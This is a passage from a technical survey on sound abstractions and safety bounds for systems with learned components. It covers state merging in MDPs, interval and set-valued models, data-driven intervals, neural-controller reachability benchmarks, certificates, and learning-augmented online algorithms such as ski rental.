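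The merged machine lacks the Markov property, the defining feature of an MDP, because the number of steps it has survived gives information about where it is. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a simpler example, which merges two states that lead to different places. No abstract MDP can be faithful to the original in that case, although a modeller can still build many, one for each way of weighting the two states.

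Keeping some of the history can correct the bound. If the engineer knows that the machine started in s, the number of steps determines its current state, so a model that counts steps gives the exact value of 0.91. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a system conditionally deterministic when every reachable abstract history determines a unique concrete history. The machine does not have this property when its starting state is unknown.

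### One action for several states

Merging also limits what a policy can do. Suppose the machine has two buttons. The left one is always safe in s and always causes a failure in t, and the right one does the opposite. A policy given the concrete state can always avoid failure, but one given only the merged state must press the left button with the same probability q in both states. It avoids failure for two steps with probability q(1 − q), which is at most 1/4, and for twenty steps with probability below one in a million.

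*An Analysis of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning From Abstracted Observations* (Starre, Loog and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a partially observable problem, where a policy that uses only the latest observation can be arbitrarily bad. Memory helps here too, because a policy that alternates between the buttons survives forever if it starts with the right one.

Merging states can even make an action that is worse in every state look better. *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (Hutter, 2014) gives an example with two states and two actions, α and β. In the first state, α gives a reward of 1/6 and β gives 0. In the second, α gives 1 and β gives 1/2. But α always leads to the first state, where rewards are lower, while β leads to either state with equal probability. An agent that always picks α therefore averages a reward of 1/6, and one that always picks β averages 1/4. In a merged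 model built from these agents' data, β has the higher expected reward, although an agent that cares only about the next reward should pick α in both states.

### A safe and an unsafe state under one label

Suppose the engineer instead merges t with the failed state. If the new group counts as working, the model has no failed state and gives a failure probability of 0. If the group counts as failed, every step from s leads to failure and the model gives 1. Only 1 is a valid upper bound on 0.91, but it is vacuous because no probability can exceed 1.

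A group that contains both safe and unsafe states has to count as unsafe, just as a bin that mixes good and bad temperatures has to count as bad. *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions* (2026) applies this rule to sets of possible next states, so a set that contains one unsafe state adds nothing to the lower bound on the probability of success. A group counts as a reached goal only if every state in it is a goal.

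Software built for another purpose may use a different convention. Tagorti and colleagues explain that classical planners treat a group of states as a goal if any member is one. This is correct for computing a lower bound on the cost of reaching the goal, but the same model would not soundly guarantee that the system reaches it.

### Samples that depend on one another

Many learning algorithms estimate transition probabilities by counting. Their guarantees rest on inequalities that limit how far an observed frequency is likely to be from the true probability, and the standard versions of these inequalities assume independent samples. *An Analysis of Abstracted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Starre, Loog and Oliehoek, 2022), an earlier version of the paper on abstracted observations, shows that merging states can break this assumption.

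In their example, the abstract state A contains the concrete states 1 and 2. State 1 leads to B with probability 0.6 and to C with probability 0.4, and state 2 has these probabilities reversed. B always leads back to state 1, and C to state 2. The agent starts in state 1 but observes only whether it is in A, B or C. Its first exit from A leads to B with probability 0.6, and its second with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. If the two exits were independent, the probability that both lead to B would be 0.6 × 0.52 = 0.312. The actual probability is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, because an exit to B returns the agent to state 1, where B is again more likely than C.

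Samples from an ordinary MDP aren't strictly independent either, but the usual inequalities still work because each visit to a state draws the next state from the same distribution, whatever happened before. Visits to an abstract state can draw from different distributions, and the past influences which one applies.

Starre and colleagues repair the proof by comparing each sample with the probabilities of the concrete state the agent was really in. Given everything that happened before, the expected difference is zero, even though the agent cannot compute the difference itself. Mathematicians call such a series a martingale difference sequence, and Azuma's inequality limits how far its sum can drift from zero. For N samples and K abstract states, the probability that the estimates are off by ε or more in total is at most

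2^K · e^(−Nε²/8).

For independent samples the exponent is −Nε²/2, so the repaired proof needs about four times as much data as it would if the samples were independent. With three abstract states, limiting the chance of an error above 0.1 to 5% takes about 4,060 samples instead of 960.

The repaired theorem guarantees that the estimate is close to an average over the concrete states the agent visited, but that average is not a bound. If the engineer runs the machine many times from a random start, each run lasts about 1.65 steps on average and ends in one failure. The estimated risk per step approaches 1/1.65, or 0.61, which gives a risk of about 0.85 over two steps. This estimate is too low, and more runs would make the engineer more confident in it without correcting it.

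A guarantee about reward therefore also requires the merged states to be similar. Starre and colleagues prove such a guarantee for R-MAX, a standard learning algorithm that explores by assigning high rewards to places it hasn't tried. The number of steps it takes depends on the number of abstract states instead of concrete ones, but the guarantee includes a penalty that grows with the square of the planning horizon. With a horizon of 100 steps, ten abstract states and transition probabilities that differ by up to 0.001 between merged states, the penalty is 148.5, which is more than the largest possible total reward of 100.

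Merging can still help when data are scarce. Jiang and colleagues divide their bound on lost reward into an error caused by merging, which more data cannot reduce, and an estimation error, which shrinks as each group of merged states has more samples. A coarse merge may therefore do better than a finer one on a small dataset but worse on a large one. Their algorithm starts with the coarse merge and switches to a finer one once the data clearly contradict the coarse model's predicted values. Their proof assumes independent samples, and they acknowledge that the data an agent collects while exploring are not strictly independent.

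### Merges that are harmless for reward

A merged model can lose the Markov property and still give the right values. One of Hutter's examples merges two states. The first always moves to a more valuable group at the next step. The second does so only half the time, but it also gives a small reward that exactly makes up for the delay. With a discount of 0.9, this reward is about 0.24 and both states have a value of 4.74. The merged model gives this value for both, even though its transition probabilities are wrong for each.

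Hutter's general condition concerns optimal action values. The optimal action value of a state and action is the expected discounted reward for taking that action and then acting optimally. Suppose that, for every action, these values differ by at most ε within each group. With a discount of g, the merged model's values are then off by at most ε/(1 − g), and its best policy loses at most

2ε/(1 − g)².

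This bound holds for any weights inside the groups and any environment, including one whose next step depends on its entire history. With g = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, the loss is at most 20 out of a possible 100. If ε is zero, the policy is optimal.

*Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes* (Majeed and Hutter, 2018) extends the result to merges that also combine different actions, with twice the loss. Its example is a grid with two nearly symmetrical halves. Majeed and Hutter reverse the effects of "up" and "down" in one half and adjust the rewards to compensate. Matching states then behave differently from one step to the next, but they can stay merged because their action values still agree.

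Merging two states can make a bound wrong even if they have the same value under their own best actions. In the two-button example, s and t have the same value for a policy that can tell them apart, but they need different buttons. Majeed and Hutter warn that a policy based on such a merge can be arbitrarily bad.

Hutter calls his approach extreme state aggregation because the number of groups it needs has a limit that doesn't depend on the size of the environment. For a loss of at most L, the limit is

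(3 / (L(1 − g)³))^k,

where k is the number of actions. With two actions, g = 0.9 and a loss of at most 1 out of 10, this is nine million groups. Finding them this way requires the optimal action values, and anyone who has those already knows the best policy. Hutter's point is that a learning algorithm can look for groups with similar action values without checking whether the merged process is Markov.

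The conditions in these results concern only reward, so the results guarantee only reward, but a safety requirement may concern something else, such as the probability of failure. Suppose a single step gives a reward of 10 in state s and 2 in state t, and a failure subtracts 10. If the step fails with probability 0.9 in s and 0.1 in t, the expected reward is 1 in both states. Merging them loses no reward, but it combines a state where the step usually fails with one where it rarely does.

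The engineer could instead score a failure as 1 and everything else as 0, so that action values are failure probabilities. The theorem then covers failures, but its condition is much harder to meet. States s and t both have a failure probability of 0.91 with two steps left, but 0.9 and 0.1 with one step left, so the model would at least have to track the number of steps left. With g = 0.99, keeping the error below one in a thousand also requires failure probabilities that agree to within one in 100,000.

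A safety bound often concerns a particular controller rather than the best possible policy. Hutter proves a similar result for this case, but it requires the controller to act the same way in every state of a group. The network in the heater example doesn't do this, because it switches the heater off at 19.3 °C, in the middle of a bin.

### Long-run averages

Discounting limits the damage from a bad merge because it gives little weight to the distant future. Engineers may instead want a long-run average, such as the share of time a system spends in a bad state. Ortner proves in *Pseudometrics for State Aggregation in Average Reward Markov Decision Processes* that merging two almost identical states can make such an average wrong by nearly its full range.

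The proof uses three states. From the first, the system moves to the second with probability 0.99 and to the third with probability 0.01 (Ortner's proof allows other numbers). From either the second or the third, it returns to the first with a probability of one in a million per step and otherwise stays where it is. The system therefore spends about 99% of its time in the second state and 1% in the third.

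The first two states have nearly the same transition probabilities, since both usually lead to the second. If a modeller merges them and averages their probabilities, the merged state leads to the third with probability 0.005 at every step. The real system can make this move only from the first state, which it rarely occupies. The merged model leaves the pair after about 200 steps and then stays in the third state for about a million. If the first two states are bad and the third is good, the share of time spent in bad states is 0.02% in the merged model but 99% in the real system.

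Ortner also proves that if the rewards and transition probabilities of merged states differ by less than ε in total, the long-run average is off by less than κε. Here κ is the mixing time, the average number of steps the system needs to reach a state drawn at random from its long-run distribution. With κ = 10 and ε = 0.001, the error is below 0.01. In the three-state example κ is about a million, so the bound is vacuous.

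## Bounds that assume the worst behaviour within each merged state

Averages over merged states do not give a bound, so a modeller who needs one can keep the transition probabilities of every concrete state in a group and assume the worst of them at each step.

The construction starts with the system's states divided into regions, like the heater's bins. For each region s and action a, the modeller computes an ambiguity set Γ(s, a) of probability distributions over the regions the system may enter next. The model then works like a game in which the controller picks an action, an imaginary adversary picks a distribution from the ambiguity set, and chance picks the next region from that distribution. The adversary can pick a different distribution each time the system returns to the same region.

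Write T(t | x, a) for the true probability that action a takes the system from the concrete state x into region t. The model is sound if, for every x in region s and every action a,

T(· | x, a) ∈ Γ(s, a).

This is the matching-steps condition with probabilities in place of arrows. Wherever the system is within the region, its true distribution is among the adversary's options, so the worst option is at least as bad as the true one. The options may also include distributions that no concrete state has. These loosen the bound, as in the worst-case model of the machine with two working states, but cannot make it false.

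### Robust dynamic programming

Suppose the controller should reach a goal within N steps without entering an unsafe region. Let Lₙ(s) be a lower bound on its chance of success from region s with n steps left, and Uₙ(s) an upper bound. Both are 1 in goal regions and 0 in unsafe ones, and with no steps left they are 0 everywhere else. In the remaining regions,

Lₙ₊₁(s) = max over a of min over γ of Σ γ(t) Lₙ(t),

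Uₙ₊₁(s) = max over a of max over γ of Σ γ(t) Uₙ(t).

The distribution γ ranges over Γ(s, a), and each sum runs over all regions t. The adversary works against the controller in the lower recursion and helps it in the upper one. This calculation is called robust dynamic programming.

The bounds stay correct at every step. If Lₙ never exceeds the true chance of success with n steps left, then its average over the true distribution of next regions cannot exceed the true chance with n + 1 steps left. The minimum over γ is at most that average, because the true distribution is one of the candidates.

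The recursions also produce a controller, which takes the maximising action from the lower recursion. *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions* uses the fact that the true chances of success of this controller and the best possible controller both lie between L_N and U_N, so a small gap also means that no other controller could do much better.

An existing learned controller fixes the action, so the recursion has no maximum over actions. If the task is only to stay safe, the recursion starts with L₀ = 1 in every safe region, and 1 − L_N is an upper bound on the probability of failure.

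### Intervals and clusters

The shape of the ambiguity sets affects how tight the bounds are and how long they take to compute. The most common choice is an interval MDP, which gives each transition probability its own lower and upper limit. The only other constraint is that the probabilities must add up to 1.

The worst distribution in such a set is easy to find. Suppose an action can lead to three regions from which the chance of success is 0, 0.5 and 1, and the transition probabilities lie in [0.1, 0.4], [0.2, 0.5] and [0.3, 0.6] respectively. The adversary must give each region at least its lower limit, which accounts for 0.6 of the probability. It then gives the worst region as much of the remaining 0.4 as its upper limit allows, which is 0.3, and gives the last 0.1 to the middle region. The chance of success is then 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.45. A helpful adversary would start with the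 best region and reach 0.75.

Gracia and Lahijanian (2025), in *Beyond Interval MDPs*, compute the limits from reachable sets. They divide the possible values of the random noise into cells, each with a known probability. For each cell, they compute a set that contains every state the system could reach from region s. The lower limit for a target region t is the total probability of the noise cells whose reachable set lies entirely inside t. The upper limit is the total probability of the noise cells whose reachable set intersects t.

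One of their examples has six regions and five noise cells, each with probability 1/5. No set reachable from region 1 fits inside a single region, so every lower limit is 0. The intervals therefore allow a distribution that gives regions 5 and 6 zero probability. In the real system, their combined probability is at least 1/5, because the fifth noise cell always leads to one of them.

A set-valued MDP keeps this information. It assigns the probability 1/5 to the cluster made up of regions 5 and 6, and the adversary can only choose how to divide it between them. The lower recursion becomes

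Lₙ₊₁(s) = max over a of Σ P(c) · min over t in K(c) of Lₙ(t),

where the sum runs over the noise cells c, P(c) is the probability of c, and K(c) is the cluster of regions that c can lead to from s under a. The adversary simply picks the worst region in each cluster, so the computer doesn't have to solve an optimisation problem over distributions.

Gracia and Lahijanian also consider interval models with extra limits on the combined probability of groups of regions. These models are tighter than ordinary interval models, but each step of the recursion requires a linear program. They prove that, for the same regions and noise cells, set-valued models are at least as tight as these models, whichever groups the modeller chooses.

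### When a finer grid does not help

With intervals, making the regions smaller may not bring the two bounds any closer together, even though the states in a smaller region behave more alike.

Suppose a system moves from position x to 2x + 4 or 2x − 4, each with probability 1/2, and succeeds if it lands above zero. From any x between 0 and 1, its chance of success is 1/2. If the abstract model merges states into regions of width 1, the states from 0 to 1 move either to between 4 and 6 or to between −4 and −2. Each of these ranges covers two regions, and which of the two the system reaches depends on x, so the probability of reaching any one of the four regions has the interval [0, 1/2]. The adversary can make the chance of success 1 by assigning 1/2 to each positive region, or 0 by assigning 1/2 to each negative region.

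Halving the width of the regions leaves the bounds at 0 and 1, as does every finer grid. The states from 0 to 0.5 then reach ranges of width 1, which again cover two regions each. The intervals limit each region to at most half the probability, but they don't require the two positive regions together to get exactly half. A set-valued model assigns probability 1/2 to the positive pair and 1/2 to the negative pair, so it gives the exact answer even on the coarse grid.

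*On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions*, also by Gracia and Lahijanian, proves a general result about this kind of example. If some set of states spreads out in one step under a fixed noise value, then on uniform grids there are tasks for which the interval bounds remain at 0 and 1. Modellers often treat the whole goal as a single region, which would fix the one-step example above. Gracia and Lahijanian explain that the problem then returns one step earlier, for the regions from which the system can reach the goal.

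They also give a condition, which they call vanishing ambiguity, under which refinement makes both bounds converge to the best achievable probability. The diameter of an ambiguity set is the largest Wasserstein distance between two of its distributions, and the condition requires the largest diameter in the model to shrink to zero as the regions shrink. The proof shows that the total error is at most the sum of the errors at the N steps, and that each of these errors goes to zero.

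Set-valued models built from reachable sets meet the condition. Their adversary can move probability only within a cluster, and a cluster is not much wider than the reachable set it covers. If K is the system's Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the system can stretch distances in one step, and regions and noise cells are at most 2η wide, then a cluster's diameter is at most (4K + 2)η. In the doubling example, by contrast, the interval model's adversary can move all the probability from around 4 to around −4 on any grid.

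Gracia and Lahijanian tested both kinds of model on a temperature controller that must bring a room to between 20.75 and 21.25 °C within 20 steps while keeping it between 19 and 22 °C. After eight refinements, with 1,280 states and 256 noise cells, the set-valued bounds were within 2% of each other. The interval bounds did not improve with refinement.

In their other test, a cart has to reach a charging station while avoiding obstacles, and if it has driven through water, it must dry off on a carpet before charging. A few added states in the model record how much of the task the cart has completed. Over 60 steps, the set-valued bounds tightened with refinement, while the interval bounds stayed close to 0 and 1 for a large part of the map.

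The negative result applies to this way of computing intervals, not to interval MDPs in general. For some simpler systems, such as linear ones with Gaussian noise, modellers can compute the tightest possible limits for each transition, and the interval bounds then converge. The positive result covers only tasks with a fixed number of steps, and it requires a fully known system with limited stretching and noise that doesn't concentrate on single outcomes. It also doesn't give the number of regions needed for a given gap, and that number can be very large for systems with many variables.

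### Proving that no controller exists

If the upper bound U_N is 0.8, no controller can succeed with probability 0.9, so the engineer can stop looking for one. A lower bound alone cannot justify this conclusion, because a low value may result from a coarse model.

*Complete Abstractions of Monotone Control Systems* (Saoud, Makdesi and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar pair of answers for systems with disturbances but no probabilities. A system is monotone if raising its state, its input or a disturbance never lowers its next state. A heated room is monotone if the input is the heater setting, because a warmer room or a higher setting never lowers the next temperature reading. Traffic flow and small electricity grids are other examples.

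Saoud and colleagues divide the states into rectangular cells and build two models, which they call a complete abstraction pair. The upper model treats the system as if it were always at the top corner of its cell, and the lower model as if it were always at the bottom corner. Suppose the room must never exceed 22 °C. The upper model overestimates the temperature, so a controller that works in that model also works in the real room. The lower model underestimates it, so if no controller works in that model, none works in the real room.

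The pair gives no answer when the lower model has a working controller and the upper model has none. Smaller cells make this less likely, and Saoud and colleagues work out how small they need to be. Let αᵢⱼ be the fastest rate at which variable j can affect the next value of variable i, and let ηⱼ be the cell width for variable j. The difference between the two models in variable i is then covered by an extra disturbance of size

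εᵢ = Σ αᵢⱼ ηⱼ, summed over j.

For example, suppose each extra degree in a room raises that room's next temperature by at most 0.8 degrees and its neighbour's by at most 0.1. With two rooms and cells half a degree wide, ε is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.45 degrees. If the lower model still has a working controller after this disturbance is added to every step, the upper model has one that lets the temperature exceed the limit by at most half a degree.

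The method applies to requirements that every lower run meets if a higher run does, such as "never exceed 22 °C". Similar results hold for the opposite kind, such as "never fall below 18 °C", but a requirement to stay between two temperatures is neither kind.

### Ambiguity sets from data

The methods described so far require the system's equations. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues, 2026) builds interval models from recorded transitions instead. Each record contains a state, an action and the next state, but not the noise that led to it.

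Each record shows where one state in a region went. If the system can stretch distances by at most a known factor, the other states in the region would have landed near it under the same noise. Nazeri and colleagues therefore draw a box around each observed next state, large enough to contain the next states of the whole region. For every target, they count how many boxes lie inside it and how many touch it.

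A standard statistical method, the Clopper–Pearson interval, turns these counts into a lower and an upper limit on the transition probability. Each limit has a small chance of being wrong. Nazeri and colleagues divide a 5% total chance of error among all the limits in the model, so that they all hold at once with at least 95% confidence. The guarantee then covers every controller, including one chosen using the same data. However, the stretching factor is an assumption, and if it is too small, the boxes are too small and the limits are unreliable.

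The number of transitions is also a difficulty because it grows with the square of the number of regions. Nazeri and colleagues reduce it by giving each coordinate of the next state its own intervals and multiplying the results. This works only if the noise affects the coordinates independently. They prove that if the coordinates of the next region depend on each other, no model of this form is sound, however wide its intervals. The table compares the two approaches' lower bounds on the chance of reaching a goal.

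| System | Samples per region and action | Intervals for whole regions | Intervals for each coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 1,000 | 35.0% | 49.4% |
| Pendulum | 25,000 | 89.3% | 90.8% |
| Unicycle | 1,000 | 0.1% | 26.8% |
| Unicycle | 25,000 | 86.1% | 92.2% |
| Planar robot | 25,000 | out of memory | 86.8% |

The model of the planar robot, which has four state variables, shrank from about 80 gigabytes to 3.4. But the pendulum requires three billion sampled transitions (25,000 for each of three actions in each of 40,000 regions), and the robot requires about 180 billion. Collecting that many is feasible in a simulator but not on a physical robot.

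Models built from data have another weakness when the system must stay safe forever. No finite number of samples can prove that a transition is impossible, so the upper limit on every transition's probability stays above zero, even for unobserved transitions into unsafe regions. The adversary can give those transitions a small probability at every step, so the system is certain to fail eventually. Nazeri and colleagues prove that the guaranteed probability of staying safe forever is therefore 0 for every controller and any amount of data, even if the real system is almost certain to stay safe.

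For a transition that never occurs in n samples, the upper limit on its probability is 1 − b^(1/n), where b is the share of the total error probability allotted to this limit. With the pendulum's grid and 25,000 samples, the limit is about 0.00086. If a single unsafe target has this limit, the guaranteed probability of staying safe is at most 92% after 100 steps, 43% after 1,000 and 0.02% after 10,000. Bounds for a fixed number of steps can therefore still be useful. The experiments in the table avoid the problem because the system's task is to reach a goal, and a run has succeeded once it gets there.

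An algorithm by Nazeri and colleagues checks in advance which requirements have this problem. To remedy it, they give the model a cautious limit on how large the noise can be, which samples cannot provide. Transitions that would need more noise than this are then impossible, and the model can still learn everything else from data.

Knowing the form of the equations can help in a similar way. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that, for linear systems, enough sampled runs make every transition either impossible or certain to have a positive probability. For nonlinear systems where only a stretching factor is known, some probability intervals still start at zero, because widening the reachable sets can add transitions that never occur in the data.

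### Neural controllers in the loop

If a neural network chooses the actions, the modeller also has to find out which actions it chooses in each region. In some regions, such as the heater's bin 19, the network chooses different actions in different states.

Bacci and Parker's tool MOSAIC, described in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), splits regions until the network's choice of action is the same throughout each one, or until they reach a set precision. For each action, it bounds the network's output over a region by passing intervals through the layers. If the bounds show that the network always or never chooses the action there, MOSAIC stops splitting the region. A sound model has to allow both actions in any small region that remains undecided. MOSAIC then builds a finite model of the network and its environment together, and looks for starting regions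 from which the system stays safe for a given number of steps.

Some trained agents choose their actions at random, with probabilities that depend on the state. Splitting cannot make these probabilities equal throughout a region, because they can change continuously. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) explains that Bacci and Parker used interval MDPs in 2022 to handle such agents. If an agent brakes with probability 0.6 at one end of a region and 0.7 at the other, the interval for braking must include both.

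Other tools start with a set of states instead of a fixed grid, compute the set of actions the network could choose, then compute the set of next states, and repeat. Unlike when bounding a single pass through a network, each output set becomes part of the next input, so errors can build up over time.

Suppose a controller halves a deviation x at every step by subtracting x/2. If x starts between −1 and 1, it lies between −0.5 and 0.5 after one step. A tool that uses only intervals subtracts [−0.5, 0.5] from [−1, 1] and gets [−1.5, 1.5]. After ten steps, the real deviation is at most about 0.001, but the computed range is almost [−58, 58]. The problem is again that intervals do not record how two numbers depend on each other, so practical tools use more precise descriptions, such as linear bounds on the network's output in terms of the state.

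An annual competition compares tools of this kind, though the organisers do not rank them. In 2026, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues ran four tools, CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach, on the same 12 benchmarks as in 2025 (*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, 2026). Some benchmarks contain several problems, and CORA's results cover 23 problems. It proved 14, found violations in 7 and left 2 open. The table shows some of these problems.

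| Benchmark | Requirement | Time covered | CORA's result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | keep a safe distance when the car ahead brakes | 5 s | proved | 3 s |
| Quadrotor | reach the target height and stay there | 5 s | proved | 33 s |
| Robot, ordinary training | avoid an obstacle and reach a goal | 6 s | proved | 412 s |
| Robot, training on sets | avoid an obstacle and reach a goal | 6 s | proved | 2 s |
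| Airplane | limit sideways drift and tilt | 2 s | violated | 7 s |
| Spacecraft docking | keep below a speed limit that depends on distance | 40 s | open | 95 s |

These controllers are tiny by current standards. The cruise controller has five layers of 20 neurons, the quadrotor controller three layers of 64, and the spacecraft controller two layers of 256. The proofs also cover only a few seconds of operation from a small set of starting states. For the cruise controller, the two cars' starting speeds vary by 0.2. For a cart that balances a pole, CORA succeeded only after the range of each of the four starting variables was cut to 40% of its original width, which leaves less than 3% of the original set.

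For the spacecraft, the sets grow too fast. Its path looks stable in simulations, but Sasaki and colleagues report that CORA's reachable set "explodes over time". The spacecraft has little room for error even at the start, because its speed can be as high as 0.396 at the corner of the starting set nearest the target, where the limit is 0.403.

Training can greatly affect how long a proof takes. The two robot networks have the same size and task, but developers trained one of them on whole sets of states instead of single points. CORA proved the requirement for that network about 180 times as fast as for the other, where it had to keep splitting the starting set into smaller pieces.

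Finding a violation is also useful, because it identifies a faulty controller. CORA first runs random simulations. If one breaks the requirement, CORA recomputes that run with sets, because an ordinary simulation contains numerical errors and so can't prove the violation. In an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, CORA confirmed near misses this way for five of eight problems.

The proofs apply only to the systems as the tools model them. In the aircraft benchmark, a pilot can follow the network's advice with several different accelerations. At each step, CORA checked either the middle one or the one that brings the aircraft closest together, rather than every sequence a pilot could choose. In most of the benchmarks, the network updates its action at fixed intervals, but immrax models it as reacting continuously, and a proof for that model does not automatically cover a controller that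 holds each action for a tenth of a second.

### Certificates instead of a grid

A certificate is a function of the state that satisfies a few conditions. Any function that satisfies them proves the requirement directly for the concrete system, without a grid or a growing set.

The simplest safety certificate is a set of states that the system cannot leave. For the invented heater, one such set is all temperatures from 18.8 to just under 21 °C. The heater is on below 19.3 °C, and the next reading is then between 19.3 and 19.8 °C. It is off at 19.3 °C and above, and the next reading is then between 18.8 and 20.5 °C. Every temperature in the set leads back into the set, and every starting temperature is in it, so the room never falls below 18.8 °C, however long the system runs.

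Certificates can also bound probabilities. Suppose a robot starts one metre from its charging station, and a cliff is ten metres from the station. At each step, the robot moves one metre towards the cliff or one metre away from it, with equal probability, and it stops if it reaches the station. Let V be the robot's distance from the station divided by ten. V is never negative, it is 1 at the cliff, and its expected value after a step equals its current value. V starts at 0.1, so the probability of ever reaching the cliff is at most 0.1, because a higher probability would mean that the expected value of V had risen. Functions whose expected value never rises are called supermartingales, and they give similar bounds for continuous systems.

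The hard part is finding a suitable function. Abate describes a method called neural proofs, in which the function is a neural network. A training procedure adjusts the network until it meets the conditions on sampled states. A solver then uses the full equations of the system to check the conditions for all states, and training resumes if the check fails. The samples only help find the function, so the proof, unlike the intervals that Nazeri and colleagues estimate from data, doesn't depend on them. The procedure can also train a controller together with its certificate, which makes it more likely that a proof exists.

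Avoiding the grid also avoids the rapid growth in the number of regions as variables are added. But the solver has to check a condition that involves the certificate, the controller and the system's equations at once, which is hard if the networks are large. If the search fails, the engineer doesn't know whether the system is unsafe or the training just missed a valid certificate. Grids, by contrast, give a lower and an upper bound even when they don't settle the question. Gracia and Lahijanian also consider certificates more conservative than abstract models, and say that certificates often cover only a limited number of steps. Abate cites newer results that cover unlimited time and prove, for some requirements, that a certificate always exists if the requirement holds, although training may still fail to find it.

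## Guarantees that hold whatever the learned component outputs

Most of the methods so far analyse the learned component or sample its behaviour. A much coarser abstract model treats the component as a single state that can produce any output. This over-approximates every network, however large or badly trained, so there is no need to analyse the network itself. The bound then has to come entirely from the part of the system that uses the outputs.

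### Ski rental with an unreliable forecast

A skier can rent skis for 1 euro a day or buy them for b euros, and doesn't know how long the season will last. For a season of x days, the lowest possible cost is the smaller of b and x. Without a forecast, the best fixed plan is to rent for b − 1 days and buy on day b, which costs at most 2 − 1/b times the lowest cost. A company renting cloud servers faces the same kind of choice.

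Suppose a learned model predicts a season of y days. A skier who trusts it completely buys on the first day if y is at least b and otherwise rents all season. If the prediction is wrong, this can cost arbitrarily more than the best choice. For example, if skis cost 100 euros and the model predicts fewer than 100 days but the season lasts 10,000, the skier pays 10,000 euros instead of 100.

Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina (2024), in *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions*, limit the loss with a trust parameter k between 0 and 1, where a smaller k means more trust. The skier buys at the start of day kb if the forecast is at least b days and day b/k if it is shorter, with both rounded up.

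Take a long forecast first. If the season ends before day kb, the skier has only rented, which is the cheapest option. Otherwise the total is at most kb in rent plus b for the skis, or (1 + k)b. If the forecast was right, the lowest possible cost is b, so the skier pays at most 1 + k times as much as necessary. If it was wrong, the worst case is a season that ends on the day of the purchase. Renting throughout would have cost at least kb, so the ratio is at most

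(1 + k)b / (kb) = 1 + 1/k.

When the forecast is for a short season and is right, the skier rents all season and pays the lowest possible cost. When such a forecast is wrong, the worst case is a season that reaches day b/k. The skier then pays at most b/k + b, whereas buying at the start would have cost b, so the ratio is again at most 1 + 1/k.

With k = 0.5, the two limits are 1.5 and 3. The table shows the costs for b = 100.

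| Forecast | Actual season | Skier pays | Lowest cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 days or more | 100 days or more | 49 + 100 = 149 | 100 | 1.49 |
| 100 days or more | 50 days | 49 + 100 = 149 | 50 | 2.98 |
| under 100 days | under 100 days | rent only | the same | 1 |
| under 100 days | 200 days or more | 199 + 100 = 299 | 100 | 2.99 |

Researchers call the limit for correct forecasts the algorithm's consistency, and the limit for arbitrary forecasts its robustness. The robustness limit of 3 needs no assumption about the model, but it is worse than the limit of 2 that the skier gets by ignoring the forecast. The skier benefits from using the forecast only if it is right often enough, which the guarantee doesn't establish.

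Kumar and colleagues also bound the ratio for forecasts that are slightly wrong. If the forecast is off by e days and the lowest cost is C, the ratio is at most 1 + k + e/((1 − k)C). With k = 0.5 and C = 100, an error of 10 days adds at most 0.2 to the ratio.

### The price of trusting a forecast

*Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms* (Wei and Zhang, 2020) proves that no deterministic algorithm has a better trade-off when b is large. Suppose the forecast is longer than (1 + k)b days. To stay within a factor of 1 + k of the optimal cost if the forecast is right, the skier must buy by about day kb. If the season then ends on the day of the purchase, the skier's cost is at least about 1 + 1/k times the optimal cost.

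Choosing the purchase day at random gives a better trade-off. With a robustness of 3, the limit for correct forecasts falls from 1.5 to about 1.22, and Wei and Zhang prove that this is the best possible. But these limits apply to the expected cost. If the random choice is day 1 and the season ends that evening, the skier pays 100 euros instead of 1.

How much an algorithm's worst case suffers when it trusts forecasts depends on the problem. Wei and Zhang also study how to schedule jobs of unknown length on a processor so that the sum of their finishing times stays low. With two jobs, an algorithm can be almost optimal when the forecasts are right and still never exceed twice the optimum. With n jobs, any algorithm that is exactly optimal for correct forecasts is n times worse than the optimum in some cases.

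The ski rental limit applies to the least favourable forecast, so an algorithm can do better on others. *Prediction-Specific Design of Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Li, Christianson and Li, 2025) gives a rule under which the skier buys on day b after a short forecast, instead of waiting until day b/k. This costs nothing extra if the forecast is right, and with k = 0.5 it lowers the worst ratio from 3 to just under 2. If the forecast is only a little above b, the skier waits until the day after the predicted end of the season. With b = 100 and a forecast of 120 days, the skier pays 120 euros if the forecast is right and at most 220 if it is wrong. For forecasts of 150 days or more, the rule is the same as before.

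Li and colleagues tested a randomised version on recorded smartphone idle periods, where the task is to choose when to switch the device to a deeper sleep state. It performed best of the four methods they compared, except when the forecasts were almost perfect and following them blindly worked better.

However, their deterministic rule is sensitive to small errors. If the forecast is 120 days and the season lasts 121, the skier pays 220 euros, whereas the original rule would have cost 149. Benomar and Perchet (2025), in *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, study a more extreme version of this problem called brittleness, where an arbitrarily small error can push an algorithm to its worst case. For example, when searching for a target along a line, an algorithm with an optimal trade-off travels at most 3 times the distance to the target if the forecast is right and at most 9 times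 if it is wrong. But it turns back exactly at the predicted position, so if a distant target lies just beyond that point, the algorithm travels almost 9 times the distance. Walking a random distance past the predicted position removes this jump but lengthens the search when the forecast is exact.

A forecast can also be a probability distribution, such as equal chances of a very short and a very long season. *Ski Rental with Distributional Predictions of Unknown Quality* (Cui and Dinitz, 2026) gives an algorithm that finds the best plan for the predicted distribution, then buys about √b days later than that plan would. Compared with the best plan for the true distribution, the extra cost is of order √b if the forecast is nearly right. With a further rule for unlikely long seasons, the extra cost is at most of order b log b, however wrong the forecast is. Adding a trust parameter restores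 the limit of 1 + 1/k, now relative to the best plan.

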